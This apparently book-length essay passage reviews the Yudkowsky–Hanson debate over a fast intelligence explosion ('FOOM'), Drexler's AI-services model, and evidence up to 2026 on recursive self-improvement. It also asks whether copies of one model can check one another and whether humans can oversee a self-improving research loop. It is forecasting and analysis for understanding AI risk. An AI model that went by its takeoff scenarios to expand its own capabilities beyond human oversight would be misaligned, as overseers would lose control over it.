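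The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team spent the 1960s building computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool takes "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

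Yudkowsky thought a mind differed from a set of tools because it could work directly on whatever made it good at working. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, he compares two investors. One spends the interest from a bond and receives the same amount every year, while the other uses it to buy more bonds and gets compound growth. Human brains have stayed roughly the same while people improved their technology, but an AI that improved its own thinking would be like the second investor. He expected this process either to peter out quickly or to run away within weeks or hours, an outcome he called "FOOM". He thought the biggest jump would come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

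He had two reasons for expecting this to happen inside one system. The first was that thinking works better when it isn't split up. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one person can. In the same way, a thousand scientists who read one another's papers are much less capable than a single mind that has read all the papers and can connect their contents directly.

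His other reason was that AIs would have trouble trading what they had learned. The AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. Even two copies of the same program, seeing an apple for the first time, might each form a concept that the other couldn't read. So each AI's improvements would stay and compound within that AI.

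Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard, after which builders can share improvements. He also thought an AI would need an enormous stock of content, including facts and anything else that helps a system direct its attention well, which is partly why he liked Cyc. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He held much the same view a decade later, when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reported his opinion that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

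### Drexler's services

Both men pictured explosive growth, but they disagreed about how much of it would happen inside one machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a fast loop doesn't need a self-improving agent. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the fact that AI systems come out of research and development, which he describes as "a bunch of tasks to automate" in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). As AI takes over more of those tasks, AI technology improves faster, even though no single system is rewriting itself.

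Suppose that one service designs networks, a second writes the code that trains them, and a third produces practice problems. Each 1% improvement in the first leads to a 1.2% improvement in the second, each 1% in the second to 0.9% in the third, and each 1% in the third to 0.8% in the first. An initial 10% gain in network design then produces a further gain of 8.6% after one round (10 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) and 7.5% after the next, so the gains shrink. If each 1% improvement in the third service instead improved the first by 1%, the further gains would be 10.8% and then 11.7%, so they would grow.

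These are the two outcomes that Yudkowsky predicted for a single mind, but here no service modifies its own code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* similarly argued that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether the new code counts as the old system or a different one. The case for one system therefore depends on the links being stronger within it than between separate systems. Yudkowsky's arguments about chimpanzees and apples are in effect arguments for this claim.

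In Drexler's model, the collection of services is general because it includes the service of developing new services. If someone needs a program for a new task, the development services build it. People can guide and monitor the process from outside the central research loop, so Drexler doesn't think human oversight has to slow it down. He also argues that radically self-modifying agents become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then other systems can do whatever people would want such agents to do.

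### How the predictions held up

General pretraining counts against Hanson's picture of many separate tools. Developers used to build separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, and a single model trained to predict text has largely replaced them. The same model can also write code and prove theorems. Yudkowsky has since claimed this as a success for his side. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that scores both men's predictions, found nothing in the debate that clearly forecast simple architectures generalising this widely.

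The same models are evidence that content matters. In the debate, Hanson said that builders would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Pretraining does almost exactly that, although nobody enters the content by hand. So whether he was right depends partly on whether web text counts as content or as raw data. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. It discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for narrow tools doing this. The systems that now work across many fields all started from human text.

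Yudkowsky did worse on hardware. He guessed in 2008 that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps one from 1996, and he expected about ten insights to close the gap between the AI of the time and human intelligence. In the past decade, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly a millionfold, and only large organisations can pay for them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson did slightly better overall and was right about compute and the value of many small improvements.

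In one post, Yudkowsky listed paths AI might take, including one he thought less likely. On this path, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that does many tasks well but can't really redesign itself. It already uses a huge amount of hardware, so adding more doesn't set off an intelligence explosion, and it improves fairly smoothly because researchers keep working on it. He wrote that this outcome would count against his view to some degree. This path is a good description of AI up to about 2025.

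He also said that, on his analysis, such a system should not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without ever gaining insight into its own workings. AI systems have now proved theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't, and no explosion in capability has followed within weeks. This seems to count against his forecast but doesn't quite refute it. Current models are still weaker than good researchers at choosing what to work on, so he could say that they haven't reached the level he meant. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic could also be the start of what he described, only much slower.

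### Do improvements spread?

Hanson was clearly closer to right about sharing. Most developers settled on one kind of network, the *transformer*, so a better way of building one can help with speech, images and text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that people can average the weights of two differently trained versions of an image generator and get a working mixture. Yudkowsky's argument about the apple implies that this should have been nearly impossible.

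Improvements to harnesses spread even more easily because they consist of ordinary code and instructions. The harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved around one Claude model also worked well with a newer one. Models from different companies can read the same English notes because pretraining taught them human languages. Yudkowsky had worried that AIs would lack a common language.

Improvements won't necessarily spread, however. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a description of Anthropic's "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same training compute (Willison, 2026). With a fourfold multiplier, a company can train the same model on 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use the 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers also stack, so two fourfold multipliers would give a factor of 16. According to the passage, this gives the company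 an advantage that is hard to copy, and Claude may eventually find new multipliers by itself.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's report. Early in the debate, Hanson had listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. If a company can prevent leaks, its gains may compound locally much as Yudkowsky expected, though because of secrecy rather than incompatible minds.

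### General models and specialists

A general model that can do every task may not be the best or cheapest system for each one. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a version of Gemini, a general model with extra training in mathematics, scored 35 on that year's problems. It worked in ordinary English and kept to the students' time limit of nine hours over two days. In this case the general model scored higher with much less help and time, although the problems were different.

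The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a system has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, allow a comparison of cost. These are results from late 2025:

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist by an Nvidia team | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |

The two systems faced slightly different sets of puzzles. The specialist solved fewer but cost about a seventh as much per puzzle solved, which is what LeCun's side of the dispute with Hassabis would expect. The team built it by training an existing small language model, with four billion weights, on a large number of artificial puzzles that bigger general models had helped produce. This fits part of Drexler's picture well, since general systems helped develop a cheap, narrow one. It fits less well with his claim that broad abilities are best built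 by combining narrow ones, because here the broad ability came first.

Some specialisation may also help a system teach itself. In the Absolute Zero experiment, the version of Qwen2.5 already specialised in programming gained about ten points overall, compared with seven for the general-purpose version, although both started at about the same level. Most of the specialist's gain was in mathematics, so specialising in programming evidently didn't stop it from improving in another field. It probably gained more than the general-purpose version because the practice consisted entirely of programs, which it could learn more from.

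### Joining them together

Most systems that have done well on technical work combine a general model with specialised parts. Qwen3-Max needed a compiler to learn Cangjie, Claude needed a proof checker to verify software libraries, and AlphaEvolve paired Gemini models with automatic tests. The specialised part is usually reliable and needs little compute, while the general model chooses its input and determines how to use the result.

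The ARC-AGI-2 figures show why the verifier matters in such a combination. Giving 100 puzzles to the specialist would cost $20, and passing the 76 it gets wrong to Claude Opus 4.5 would cost another $167. The total of $187 is less than the $220 it would cost to use Claude on all of them. The combination would solve at least as many puzzles as Claude alone, and more if the specialist could solve some that Claude couldn't. But this works only if something can tell which 24 of the specialist's answers are right. The puzzles don't come with a way to check, so in practice someone would have to pay for both systems on most puzzles and then guess which answer to trust.

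A hybrid seems like a compromise between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views, and the human brain may itself be a hybrid. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* gives the example of people who, after an injury to one region of the brain, can still recognise objects but not faces. In people born blind, the region that normally handles vision can take on reading braille. The brain therefore seems to have specialised parts and some general ability to form new ones. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a brain contains specialised parts that pass information around, and called this an "economy of mind". He claimed only that the whole economy had to be within one system.

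### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Once the loop includes compilers, proof checkers and several models, it is no longer obvious what is improving itself. Salvaggio raises this question as a criticism of the whole idea. He argues that the answer depends on where people draw the boundary of the system, and that something has to supply the signal for improvement and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Here are four places where the boundary could go:

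| Boundary | What the loop changes | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | The weights | Test problems, harness, chips |
| A model and its harness | Code, tools and instructions | The weights, the tests, the rules for choosing versions |
| An AI company | Models, code and research methods | Chips, electricity, investment, new staff |
| The AI industry and its suppliers | All of these, including chips and data centres | Raw materials, customers, laws |

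The word "self" is misleading if the boundary is narrow, because most of what drives the improvement lies outside it, and almost meaningless if the boundary is very wide. If the self includes the whole economy, it has been improving itself for centuries. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that ordinary economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier. Cheaper transport, for example, allows more specialised industries, including industries that improve transport.

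People who take the loop seriously now mostly treat the whole company, rather than a single system, as what improves itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, expects the effective workforce of each leading laboratory to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI agents. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that it said had helped to create itself. But in the announcement, quoted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), OpenAI credits the model's rapid improvement to research projects that had run for months or years across the whole company, and says that Codex was speeding those projects up. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to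 a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The best reply to Salvaggio is that the loop doesn't need a self. In Drexler's model, it is enough that AI technology speeds up the research that produces more AI technology. METR similarly studies the loop to forecast what AI will be able to do, using models in which AI speeds up AI research. For forecasting, the useful question about any boundary is how much of what comes from outside it is scarce and slow to grow. By Amdahl's law, people who do an essential 1% of a company's work limit its speed whether or not they count as part of the self.

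This answers the objection about the word, but not another that Salvaggio raises. He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker. AI agents are usually copies of one model with the same training, so he expects them to converge on the same tasks and ideas unless something adds variety. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the human researchers graded them. The agents built the experimental set-up well but failed badly at the rest. They didn't take in feedback, and they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously stopped working.

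Newer models may do better, and a single experiment can't show that the weakness is permanent. But R-Zero is independent evidence of the same problem. Its questions became repetitive and then its scores fell, even though it had two copies of a model playing different roles. Copies of one model are also poor checks on one another because they tend to make the same mistakes, as NELL's two methods did in the cookie case.

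Splitting the loop into many services, as Drexler suggests, doesn't fix this if they all run on the same model. At Anthropic, for instance, Claude writes most of the code, checks every change and judges which attempts succeeded. A company could use models from several developers, but those models have learned from much of the same text, so they probably share some mistakes. Experiments are a better source of variety because their results don't depend on what any model predicts. Someone still has to choose experiments that could prove the model wrong, and at present people do most of that.
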